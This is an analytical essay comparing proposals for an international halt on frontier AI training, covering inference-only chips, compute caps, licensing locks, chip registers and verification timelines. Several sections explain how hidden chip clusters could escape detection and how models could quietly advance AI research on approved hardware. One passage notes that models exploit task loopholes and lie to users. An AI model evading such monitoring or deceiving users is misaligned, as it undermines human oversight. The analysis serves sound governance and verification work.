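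If factories needed two years to prepare and then replaced a fifth of the world's AI chips each year, the last old chips would go out of service at the end of year seven. After six years, a fifth would remain. If the world started with five million chips, that would be a million, ten times the 100,000 that Fithian gives as a minimum for GPT-6 Astra. On this timetable, the hardware itself would prevent a frontier run only near the end of the pause.

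The plan would therefore do little in its early years if AI were advancing very fast. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* makes a similar objection to industrial policy, arguing that decisions about new factories matter over the next decade but not before 2028. Governments that expected a crisis in two years would get most of their protection from registers and inspectors. But unlike most halts, which become easier to break as chips accumulate, the hardwired pause would become harder to break with time.

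The cost is harder to judge. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that a pause in training would slow AI companies' growth only slightly, because they could keep selling access to current models. The hardwired pause would cost chipmakers much more, since it would end production of their most valuable goods. It would also leave a gap of perhaps two years with no new AI chips of either kind. All inference would then have to run on existing chips, though those now used for training could help.

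### Chokepoints in the supply chain

Making an advanced chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and the lack of one input can stop production. Some inputs have a single supplier. ASML, whose monopoly MIRI's draft also relies on, buys the mirrors for its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from one German company, Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to buy one in secret. Eichengreen and his co-authors would control the sale of these machines, training-capable chips and refined rare earths.

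PauseAI's *Building the pause button* adds that the machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan, and that they already need Dutch export permits. It concludes that in some ways the pause button already exists.

Relying on ASML's control of EUV machines to enforce the hardwired pause is too optimistic. An EUV machine prints whatever pattern the factory gives it, including those for phone and laptop processors, so if ASML switched it off, production of permitted and forbidden chips would stop alike. To allow one AI chip and ban another, governments would need to know which designs each factory was printing and how many chips it made. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly. Control over lithography is more useful for preventing a government from building a new factory outside the agreement, and for threatening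 factories that break the rules.

Governments might judge intent better by tracking orders for stacked high-speed memory and advanced packaging. Nvidia's data-centre chips use both, but the HC1 needs neither, so if most inference chips followed its design, large orders for either would be suspicious. Some inference chips would still need them, and officials would have to check those orders individually.

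China is the main uncertainty. Fithian says it has come closest to making every part of the chip supply chain at home. It can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still imports other components. He thinks the United States and its allies could slow China if it openly refused to pause, but that a pause with China's agreement would be more effective. *Building the pause button* lists the Chinese company SMEE alongside ASML as a maker of lithography machines. A ten-year plan cannot rely on China still needing foreign components in year eight.

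### Scientific preserves

Scientists also train models of things like proteins and the weather, usually on far fewer chips than a frontier model needs. Eichengreen and his co-authors suggest that, with enough cooperation, countries could set up "scientific preserves" under international governance, where researchers could use training-capable chips for work declared in advance and carried out openly. MIRI's draft instead makes exceptions for particular projects. A preserve would be easier to inspect because all the exempted chips would be in a few known places.

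The op-ed leaves open who would run the preserves and how large they would be. Size matters because a host government could seize the chips. A preserve with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about four years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the earlier example on 100,000 H100s. That would give other countries plenty of time to respond. But if better methods cut the computation needed threefold each year, a government that seized the chips after two years could train an equally capable model in about five months. So the preserves would have to shrink as methods improved, or be located in countries that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily coerce.

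### Aguirre's caps and licences

"How to not build AGI", a chapter of Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes limits on both training and running models. He wants to prevent artificial superintelligence and, through liability and regulation, systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. His first condition is that the United States and China each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence.

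| Provision | Total computation | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports to a regulator | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Hard cap | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

Aguirre's cap on total computation covers everything that goes into a model's output, and regulators could adjust both of his caps. The cap on total computation is a thousand times MIRI's limit on training. The example run on 100,000 H100s would use half of it, and a run of the same length on the same number of chips twice as fast would reach it. The cap would therefore have stopped few training runs when he proposed it, though the largest runs of 2026 may already be close to it.

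The speed cap has no equivalent in the other plans. It would limit one AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s and hundreds of times that of the group of chips that normally serves a large model. Ordinary users would never notice it. The cap is meant to prevent a runaway, in which a system with enormous computing power improves AI faster than people can follow. Regulators would have to decide when many copies of a model working together count as one system, because a company could otherwise stay under the cap by dividing the work.

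Companies would start by sending regulators quarterly estimates of their computation. Over time, cryptographic proof of the total computation behind each output would replace these estimates. Aguirre expects regulation to take years, so he proposes quickly making developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm, even when they had not been careless.

The caps would be legal limits, with the chips as a backup means of enforcement. A "governor", the body that controls the locks, could issue licences like those in the Compute Pause Button, each covering a fixed amount of computation. Other functions would limit which chips can connect to each other, cap how fast a model runs, or shut a chip off based on its location. Aguirre argues that phones already use similar controls to bind hardware to approved software, and that the relevant AI chips have enough security hardware for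 a first version.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more demanding design. Each chip would have around a thousand small security blocks that need fresh licences, perhaps twice a day. A block generates a random number, and the governor signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The block then checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit at the factory. Old licences don't work because the number changes each time. With so many blocks, an attacker cannot unlock the chip by defeating just one.

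Governments already have a reason to want licensing locks. *5G CATS* (2026) explains that American export controls govern the sale of chips but do not verify where they end up. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a Californian server business on charges of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. With a licensing lock, the governor could have stopped renewing the chips' licences once it learned of the diversion.

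China would be less enthusiastic, because its data centres would depend on American permission if Washington held the keys. Chinese buyers would then choose other chips. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes open-source security hardware whose rules several states would set together through a cryptographic procedure, so that no single government could change them. This approach suits a halt between rivals, but it depends on hardware that can resist tampering by a state, and on the United States giving up a power over its exports that it would like to have.

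### Removing the ability or withholding permission

The two proposals differ most in what happens when an agreement fails. Under Aguirre's plan, data centres would still be full of chips that can train. If two governments had to sign each licence, one of them could break the agreement only by defeating the locks, but it would then have a working training cluster. A government that controlled its own licences could have one within hours. Under the hardwired pause, once inference-only chips had replaced the old ones, a government that abandoned the agreement would have to redesign its chips and restart production before it could begin training, which would probably take years.

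Licences are more flexible than hardwiring. A regulator who set a limit too high could lower it in the next licence, whereas a factory that built the wrong model into its chips would have to make new ones. Many of Aguirre's chips would also be the ones that companies already want to buy. As long as nobody defeats the locks, a licensing system would be much cheaper to end than a hardwired one.

Existing chips are a problem for both, because they would still be able to train models and most have no lock of the *Embedded Off-Switches* kind. Adding the first version that Aguirre describes would require Nvidia and the chips' owners to cooperate, and a government that kept its chips offline could refuse the update. Limits on connections would help with chips in known buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to keep traffic outside an approved group of chips below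 one gigabyte a second. Nobody has published an analysis of whether this would prevent frontier training while still allowing other large calculations. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

Combining inference-only chips with a licensing lock seems best. These chips could not easily train models, and the governor could switch them off if an approved model turned out to be dangerous.

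### Dangerous models on permitted chips

The hardwired pause assumes that existing models are safe enough to use. If somebody has already trained a dangerous system, controls on training matter less and governments have to restrict inference, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out. *The Closing Window* describes two ways to do this: detecting prohibited work, or verifying that chips run only approved models. A chip with one approved model built in meets the second requirement without any monitoring. A programmable inference chip meets it only if its approval check works. Old chips could run any model their owners had.

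Approval would be very hard to undo. Developers now correct a model's faults by training it further, which nobody could do with a built-in model. If users discovered in year four that an approved model could help someone make a pathogen, operators could only add filters, switch off the chips, or accept the danger. So the models would need much stricter testing before approval than companies give them now. The op-ed does not identify who would approve them.

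Like ControlAI's training thresholds, the hardwired pause misses the gains a model makes by working longer on each question. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, about an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, argues that export controls aimed at training overlook the growing importance of inference. The hardwired pause would also encourage factories to make more and faster inference chips, so far more copies of the same model could run by the end of the decade. Aguirre's speed cap at least addresses this, though 10^20 FLOP per second is a loose limit.

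Holliday responds to the fear that AI will improve itself by arguing that an inference-only chip cannot train new models, whether a person or another model gives the instructions. That is correct, but an approved model could still use permitted chips to research better training methods, which a government with a hidden stock of old chips could then use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises this problem and adds that inference needs so few chips that inspectors would have to monitor virtually every cluster to be confident of preventing it.

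### New training methods

The op-ed proposes no restrictions on research into training, though its authors concede that cheating becomes easier to hide as methods improve. If better methods kept cutting the compute a run needs by the usual factor of three each year, the total reduction over ten years would be about 59,000-fold, and a run that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need two. If the pause slowed the yearly reduction to a factor of 1.5, the run would still need only about 1,700 chips. These figures are for matching the old frontier, and going beyond it would take more chips. Still, a ten-year pause looks plausible only if progress in training methods slows sharply, or if nearly all the old chips are gone by then.

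The treaty draft on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* includes an article, *Restricted Research*, that would ban such research. The article would also restrict advances in fabricating AI-relevant chips, and a strict reading might cover some of the work needed to manufacture chips with built-in models. A government that wanted both policies would have to write an exception for inference-only designs.

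Engineers might also find a way to train without the operations that the new chips lack. Some existing methods only run a model forwards, try small random changes to the weights and keep those that help. These methods are far less efficient for large models, and on a chip with fixed weights they could train only adapters. Programmable inference chips are more vulnerable to these methods, and their designers can only block the methods they know about.

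Aguirre is more open about this weakness. He concedes that as hardware gets faster, his caps would apply to ever smaller clusters, eventually perhaps single chips, and that better algorithms may require lower limits or make computation a poor guide to danger. Any plan that extends limits to small machines will face resistance. When the idea of phone and laptop chips that could not train AI came up, an Astral Codex Ten reader wrote that locks on their own computer were what frightened them.

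### Whether the makers would cooperate

Nvidia has the most to lose from the hardwired pause. A ban on training-capable chips would move business towards companies such as Taalas, or towards Broadcom and Marvell, which help customers design specialised chips. Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent on the Monday after Amodei's September call to slow down, and AMD's fell 4 per cent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called doomsday scenarios totally unfounded.

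Makers have been more willing to add controls to the chips they already sell. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), by December 2025 Nvidia had built technology to verify chips' locations, and a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act the following March. TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants emergency switches in AI clusters because software safeguards assume the hardware is secure. A company that supports a switch it controls may oppose one controlled by two governments, but Aguirre's plan would start from tools the industry is already making.

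In September, before the hardwired paper came out, smaller AI companies raised a different objection to the industry's calls for a slowdown. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, who puts its model about six months behind the leaders, told WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that whoever had the strongest model when a freeze began would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former US trade commissioner, warned that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves or close.

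Building approved models into hardware would make this worse. If a company's model were built into millions of chips, the company would keep those customers for as long as the chips lasted, and competitors could not win them over with a better model. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation keeps them from exploiting their market power. Price controls or compulsory licensing of the approved models could do that. Governments would need to settle the terms before production began, since the owners of the chosen models would have much less reason to bargain afterwards.

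## Would the early controls hold until full verification is ready?

All the plans begin with controls that exist today: chip registers, inspectors, limits on the links between chips and, where nothing else works, cutting the power. Under the plans, better verification equipment would take over after some years. Meanwhile, the early controls weaken because better training methods let a small group of chips do what once took a very large one. The plans therefore work only if the equipment is ready in time and covers the chips that pose the danger.

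In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to work out how small a group of chips can get before governments can no longer police it. Both work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, and Koopmanschap helped write the Compute Pause Button proposal.

### Three tasks, unevenly covered

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has kept out of monitoring. They sort the measures in eight published proposals by task. The eight are MIRI's draft agreement, *A Narrow Path*, the Pause Button, Aguirre's essay, and four surveys of verification methods, by Scher and Thiergart, Harack and colleagues, Wasil and colleagues (2024), and Baker and colleagues (2025).

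The proposals include 15 kinds of measure for monitored chips, 11 for new chips and eight for hidden ones. The Pause Button and Aguirre's essay include no way to find hidden chips. Only MIRI's draft requires owners to gather their chips into monitored buildings. The counts include any measure a proposal mentions, however briefly, so they reflect coverage rather than quality.

Four of the eight also limit computation. The table gives the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, with speeds converted to H100 equivalents. The last column adds how long 10,000 hidden H100s would take to reach the amount of computation each plan bans, if each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second.

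| Plan | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Chips licensed or monitored above | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 | 28 hours |
| Compute Pause Button | 10^25 FLOP | not given | not given | 12 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100 | 3 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | 3 years |

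*A Narrow Path* also sets a speed limit of 10^19 operations a second, which is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. This is presumably the data-centre cap that Miotti mentioned in his interview without giving a number.

The compute limits in the bans differ by a factor of a thousand. A low limit gives more protection if everybody obeys it, but it is much harder to enforce because a far smaller hidden stock of chips is enough to break it. MIRI's draft sets the lowest limit, so it needs the best detection of the four. It proposes six of the eight kinds of detection measure, including satellites, power records and rewards for whistleblowers.

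### How small a hidden site can get

Koopmanschap and Barten expect two of the tasks to stay manageable even if the limits have to fall. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building if they can't tell what its chips are doing. New chips are traceable because so few companies make them and nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the stacked memory these chips use, and TSMC dominates advanced packaging.

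Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first on hidden chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues reach a comparable figure by looking at smuggling, which they estimate has brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

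A government may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers buildings that hold only about 15 per cent of the chips. Epoch looked only for the biggest sites, and a government with legal powers would find many more.

Satellites detect large data centres well but can miss smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a shipping container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

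Electricity records can confirm a suspicion about a building but rarely give grounds for one, because many sites use a lot of power. A 2023 estimate found that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection breaks down at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is deliberately hiding the site, and quickly gets much worse below that size. Scher and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2025. They thought intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, were unsure about 1,000, and expected real difficulty below 100.

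Deliberate concealment makes the estimate worse and much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They say concealment needs more investigation, and a halt between rivals depends on this question more than on anything else in their paper.

The 10,000 figure could be too high or too low. It rests on one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may see more than the public does. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. If either country cannot be sure that the other's investigators are looking hard, sites well above 10,000 could stay hidden.

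### Following the chips instead of the buildings

Scher and Thiergart had already argued in 2024 that governments should track AI chips instead of searching for data centres, mainly because of distributed training. A developer could split one run across twenty sites of 5,000 chips each, none of them large enough to notice. They suppose that splitting the run might cost 30 per cent more, which a government determined to cheat would pay. A site of 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 megawatts, and the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the same computing needs less power over time.

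The breakdown point is an estimate for one site, so a government that could hide several sites of fewer than 10,000 chips each could have a total hidden stock well above that estimate.

They add that an agreement regulates the chips. Data centres use more than 80 per cent of their electricity for work other than AI, so inspectors who started with buildings would spend most of their time in the wrong ones, including some that run classified networks.

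The argument is convincing for chips that have not yet been made. It is less convincing for the millions already sold, which have to be traced through sales records, resales and, for some, smuggling. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors should monitor construction as well. If governments tracked new chips perfectly from the first day of a halt, the stock of hidden chips could only shrink after that. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would then matter only when the agreement begins. In practice, the search has to continue if it misses hidden chips at the start.

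### How long the better equipment would take

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates how long it would take to develop secure controls on the chips themselves. The estimates depend on the attacker. Scher and colleagues use the ones for a capable state that would try to break the controls but would suffer badly if caught, which fits a halt between rivals. For that case, the estimate is two to five years for strong mechanisms and only months for weaker ones that might be enough.

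After development, somebody has to put the mechanisms on the world's chips. Aarne and his co-authors allowed about four years for new chips to replace the old. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about retrofitting, which they think could take one to two years if governments are already tracking the chips. Adding the stages together gives:

| Route | Development | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
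| Retrofit existing chips that governments already track | 2–5 years | 1–2 years | 3–7 years |
| Replace them with secure new chips | 2–5 years | about 4 years | 6–9 years |

The time needed to develop verification counts only from when serious work begins. Scher and colleagues, writing almost two years after the CNAS report, knew of no significant progress and so counted two to five years from the time they wrote. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay on secure hardware, takes about a year off the CNAS estimate for the strongest solutions because of later work, though it says the right adjustment is very unclear. That reduction seems generous given the progress the essay describes. The add-on security boxes known as FlexHEG received about $4 million in November 2024 and had a successful early demonstration that month, but nobody was running a FlexHEG project when the essay appeared.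 A few start-ups were still working on tamper-proof enclosures.

Harack and colleagues, in the Oxford Martin report, think that governments could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One scheme for doing so would require engineers to build narrow-purpose verification devices and install them in data centres. It would also require the parties to create a data centre that each can verify, where computers check sensitive records without revealing them.

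Their estimate is sturdier than it sounds because it rests on pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that methods improve fast, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that an agreement may have to cover. But they find that states learn little about each other's computing without cooperation, so the scheme checks the chips that a government admits to having.

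Work published in 2026 makes the devices look closer to ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway between a data centre's network and the outside world that would store fingerprints (short codes computed from the data) of everything passing through. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with what the operator declares. The gateway would use passive splitters in the optical fibre and chips whose circuits are set after manufacture, so a saboteur in the supply chain could not know in advance what to attack. Even on extreme assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, which ordinary equipment can handle. One server or rack for each side would be enough for a realistic trial. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for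 a few months.

A demonstration would still be a long way from equipment that two hostile governments accept. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes another system that engineers could add to existing chips, but the design is still being checked for flaws on paper before any laboratory tests. It also assumes guards and inspections, so it would make resident inspectors more useful without replacing them. The private checking of records has at least a small precedent. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how several organisations could inspect code together and then run it on data that none of them revealed to the others.

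None of this equipment finds hidden chips. An earlier version of the gateway design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), excludes undeclared computing entirely, and a secure mechanism can't be fitted to a chip that no inspector has seen. Better equipment would ease the inspectors' work in declared data centres, where the early controls are strongest. It would help only indirectly with hidden chips, where the controls are weakest, by freeing inspectors to search and by making it harder for declared sites to do part of a secret run.

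### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose that a government keeps 10,000 H100s, a stock at the breakdown point, out of the register. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, together they perform 10^19. They would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft after

10^24 ÷ 10^19 = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours.

A frontier run takes much longer. In 2025 Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same size as the example run used earlier. For that, the hidden chips would need

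5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months.

The assumed speed favours the cheater. It is based on 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assumed for 16 chips. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak, the frontier run would take about four years. But at the higher speed, 100,000 hidden chips, the most that Koopmanschap and Barten seriously consider, would finish it in two months.

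Starting on the first day of a halt, a hidden stock of 10,000 chips could break the legal limit over a weekend, but it would need a year and a half or more to train a model at the 2025 frontier. The danger depends on what such a model could do, and companies have been selling access to models of that class since 2025. A halt is meant to prevent more capable models. A training run ten times as large as that 2025-frontier run would take the same chips almost 16 years if training methods did not improve.

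If algorithmic progress stays at about threefold a year, the cluster needed for a given result shrinks ninefold in two years and 243-fold in five. A cheat who wanted the 5 × 10^26 result in 19 months would need 10,000 chips at the start of the halt, about 1,100 after two years and 41 after five. Those 41 chips would fit in a few racks and draw no more electricity than a small office building.

With threefold progress, the owner of 10,000 hidden chips could also finish the larger run in about three and a half years in total, because the same amount of computing would achieve much more later in the period. That is near the low end of the three-to-seven-year range for retrofitting declared chips, and the retrofit would not cover the hidden ones.

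### What research restrictions would buy

MIRI's draft bans research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. It needs this ban because faster progress would let fewer chips achieve the same result. The table gives the number of H100s that would match the 5 × 10^26 result in 19 months at different rates of progress. The two slower rates are illustrations, since nobody has measured how much a ban would slow progress. Koopmanschap and Barten leave that question to future work.

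| Years into the halt | Progress of 3× a year | Progress of 1.5× a year | Progress of 1.2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 4,400 | 6,900 |
| 5 | 41 | 1,300 | 4,000 |
| 10 | less than 1 | 170 | 1,600 |

At 1.5-fold progress, the hidden stock would need about seven years, instead of three and a half, to complete the run ten times as large. At 1.2-fold, it would need about eleven. Either period is long enough for most of the equipment to arrive and for intelligence services to have several more chances to find the site.

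If progress were slow, chip failures would also help the controls hold. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, and monitored factories would supply no replacements. If half of a hidden stock of 10,000 chips failed within five years, the remaining 5,000 would be only just enough to match the old result at 1.2-fold progress, but more than a hundred times what a cheater would need at threefold progress.

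A halt would probably slow progress somewhat even without a research ban, but would not stop it. Many improvements come from small experiments, and the draft lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. The ban therefore has to cover work that looks like ordinary computer science, which Scher and colleagues concede is difficult to enforce. Still, even a partly effective ban would help a great deal. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.5 each year instead of three, the necessary cluster after five years would be 32 times larger than at the faster rate.

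### Where the limits on links run out

Better training methods also weaken the limits on links inside declared data centres. These limits divide a data centre into groups too small to train anything important, but as methods improve, smaller groups become sufficient. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring does not get weaker as the dangerous cluster shrinks, because inspectors watch each chip individually. Their argument holds for the checks that establish what a chip is computing, but not for the limits on links.

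At the same useful speed as before, a group of 128 chips, the size Scher and Thiergart use as their example, would need about 124 years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on its own. Cutting its links to the other groups is therefore a strong safeguard at first. After three years of threefold yearly progress, the group would need under five years for the same result, and after five years about six months. Each group in the building could then potentially train a frontier model on its own, even if the wiring had not changed since inspectors approved it. After five years of 1.5-fold yearly progress, the group would still need about 16 years.

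The limits on links would fail to enforce MIRI's own legal threshold of 10^24 FLOP even sooner, because the same 128 chips would pass it in about 90 days without exchanging data with chips outside their group. To enforce that threshold, a technical body would have to use much smaller groups, which could not run the largest models, or supplement the limits on links with people and instruments that monitor what the chips are doing.

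So inspectors would need those other checks within about three years if research went on as usual. The retrofit schedule meets that date only if everything goes well. If it slips, the draft's switch-off rule still applies as a last resort, and it doesn't depend on any new invention. But a growing number of data centres would then be switched off while governments were trying to keep public support for the halt.

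### Which sequences have time to spare

MIRI's sequence of steps does best on this test, provided that the research ban is at least partly effective. It halts training while dangerous training still requires a large cluster, and it starts the registration deadline and the tracking of factories immediately, so the hidden stock of chips cannot grow. It is weakest for clusters between 16 chips, where the duty to register starts, and about 10,000, where satellites start to help. Sales records, informants and domestic police have to cover that range. They can probably do so against companies, but they offer much less against a government that directs its own police.

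ControlAI's limits on chips would not hold for the 20 years its moratorium is meant to last, because its ban on AI improving AI leaves human researchers free to improve training methods. If methods improved threefold a year, the cluster needed to match the 5 × 10^26 result in 19 months would fall below the licensing threshold of 100 H100s after a little more than four years. At 1.5-fold a year, it would do so after about eleven. The safety board could lower the threshold as methods improved, but each reduction would bring many more chip owners under licensing, and the first international inspectors might arrive only halfway through the process.

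Plans that build verification first have all the equipment ready when the halt starts, which fully solves the problem of declared chips. But the preparation period makes the problem of hidden chips worse unless chip tracking starts on its first day. Over three years of preparation, more efficient chips could give a site drawing just under 10 megawatts about four times as much computing as today, and research could make each operation 27 times as effective. Together, these would give a cheat about a 110-fold gain without drawing more power. Tracking every new chip from the start would remove the fourfold gain. Only limits on research could reduce the rest, and plans that prepare first do not generally include them.

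The hardwired pause gets stronger as registered old chips are retired, but unregistered ones can stay in use. In the illustrative timetable above, the last registered old chips retire after seven years. By then, unrestricted research with threefold annual progress would have cut the necessary cluster from 10,000 chips to about five. The plan therefore depends as much as MIRI's does on finding unregistered old chips early. Aguirre's licences depend on this too, since his essay offers no way to find a chip whose owner refuses the lock.

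Whatever the order, the most useful step is therefore to build a reliable record of where the chips are, starting with those that leave the factory this month. Governments could do this before agreeing on anything else.

### Whether existing models are still safe to run

MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use because Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 could contribute little to AI research. They say the arrangement would fail if somebody had already trained an AI that could do a substantial part of that research, since it could find more efficient methods and so make up for the limits on hardware. Governments would then have to control inference as well as training, with more intrusive checks.

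By September 2026 the companies were reporting something close to that. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic reported in a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

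These are the companies' own figures. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads". People still set the priorities at OpenAI, and according to Help Net Security they had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Neither report establishes how much faster the underlying methods now improve. But the premise was that existing models did not obviously seem capable of such work, and nobody could make that claim about the models of late 2026 with the same confidence. A negotiator should now assume that running these models can advance AI research until somebody shows otherwise.

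The research ban would fail first. The draft enforces it by tracking a few thousand specialists, whom officials can interview and whose employers they know. This would miss an AI model working on training methods in an approved data centre. Instruments that distinguish inference from training would not catch it either, because they would correctly record inference whether the model was answering customers' questions or designing a more efficient way to train its successor. The slower columns in the table above would then be out of reach, and automated work could push progress above threefold.

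The verification equipment would also face stronger opponents. Scher and Thiergart cite a study of data-centre security in which the most dangerous attack involves about a thousand people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They suggest that if AI systems reached the level of human experts, such an operation might look more like 100,000 AIs. Software could improve in response, but mechanisms built into chips are slow to replace and would have been designed before these attackers existed.

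Scher and Thiergart offer two remedies, and neither is ready. One is to keep a model's weights in a few very secure buildings and monitor all the work done there. They warn that this may be the only chance to monitor inference. Security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build, and this remedy cannot help with models whose weights are already public. The other is to train models to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. They think a few years of substantial effort could probably achieve this for the systems of 2024, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Traffic records like those the gateway design would keep for a cluster could help inspectors check either remedy.

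A cruder fix, available sooner, would be for governments to allow only models no more capable than those of August 2025, the models Scher and colleagues' argument was about, and withdraw later ones from general use. Companies would lose their best products as well as their training programmes, and customers would lose models they had built their work around. Inspectors would also need to establish which model a chip is running. To catch a state lying about this, they would, for now, have to read the code on site.

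## What would allow frontier training to resume?

Under MIRI's draft agreement, better verification would allow data centres and chip factories to reopen, but no improvement in it would be enough for frontier training to resume. Inspectors can establish that people are obeying a halt, but whether a more capable model would be safe to build is a separate question, which somebody has to answer before the halt can end deliberately.

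### Four conditions in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, should have a record of several years of solving problems in their field. Experts should agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. Governments should have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models. Any superintelligence should be built with due caution by a project under worldwide monitoring. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, and leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

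Outsiders could examine the field's record fairly easily, and Scher and colleagues already use it as evidence that the field is not ready. Users can still trick frontier models into giving answers that developers try to prevent, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' best efforts. If those problems were still unsolved in year eight of a halt, the field's record would still be poor.

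A good record would prove less than a bad one, because it would come from models within the halt's limits. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Five years of success with weaker models would be some evidence about stronger ones, but experts would still have to judge whether the methods carry over without having tested them there.

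The halt could also slow the research needed to end it. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful too, so officials might treat it as forbidden capabilities research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that monitoring researchers' computers could help governments prohibit dangerous work while allowing beneficial work, though the people reviewing the logs would still need to tell the two apart.

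Some people expect a short pause to be enough because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to do such research might not solve the problems quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to trust the systems' work, or a way to get useful work from systems they did not trust. These objections are strong against a plan to stop briefly, build an AI researcher and have it finish the alignment research, but weaker against using existing models as assistants during a long halt, since that needs no new training. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the models were not also being used to find ways to train with less compute.

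### Review, amendment and withdrawal

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, so the halt continues until someone acts to end it. Every three years after the agreement takes effect, the Executive Council invites all members to a conference to assess whether the agreement is achieving its purposes. Members of the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties hold such reviews every five years. Scher and colleagues chose three because AI changes quickly, and they think the interval may need to be even shorter.

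Only the council, not the conference, can amend the agreement and so end the halt. It must do so by consensus, which at first requires both the United States and China to agree. Other members can recommend an amendment, which the council must consider but need not follow.

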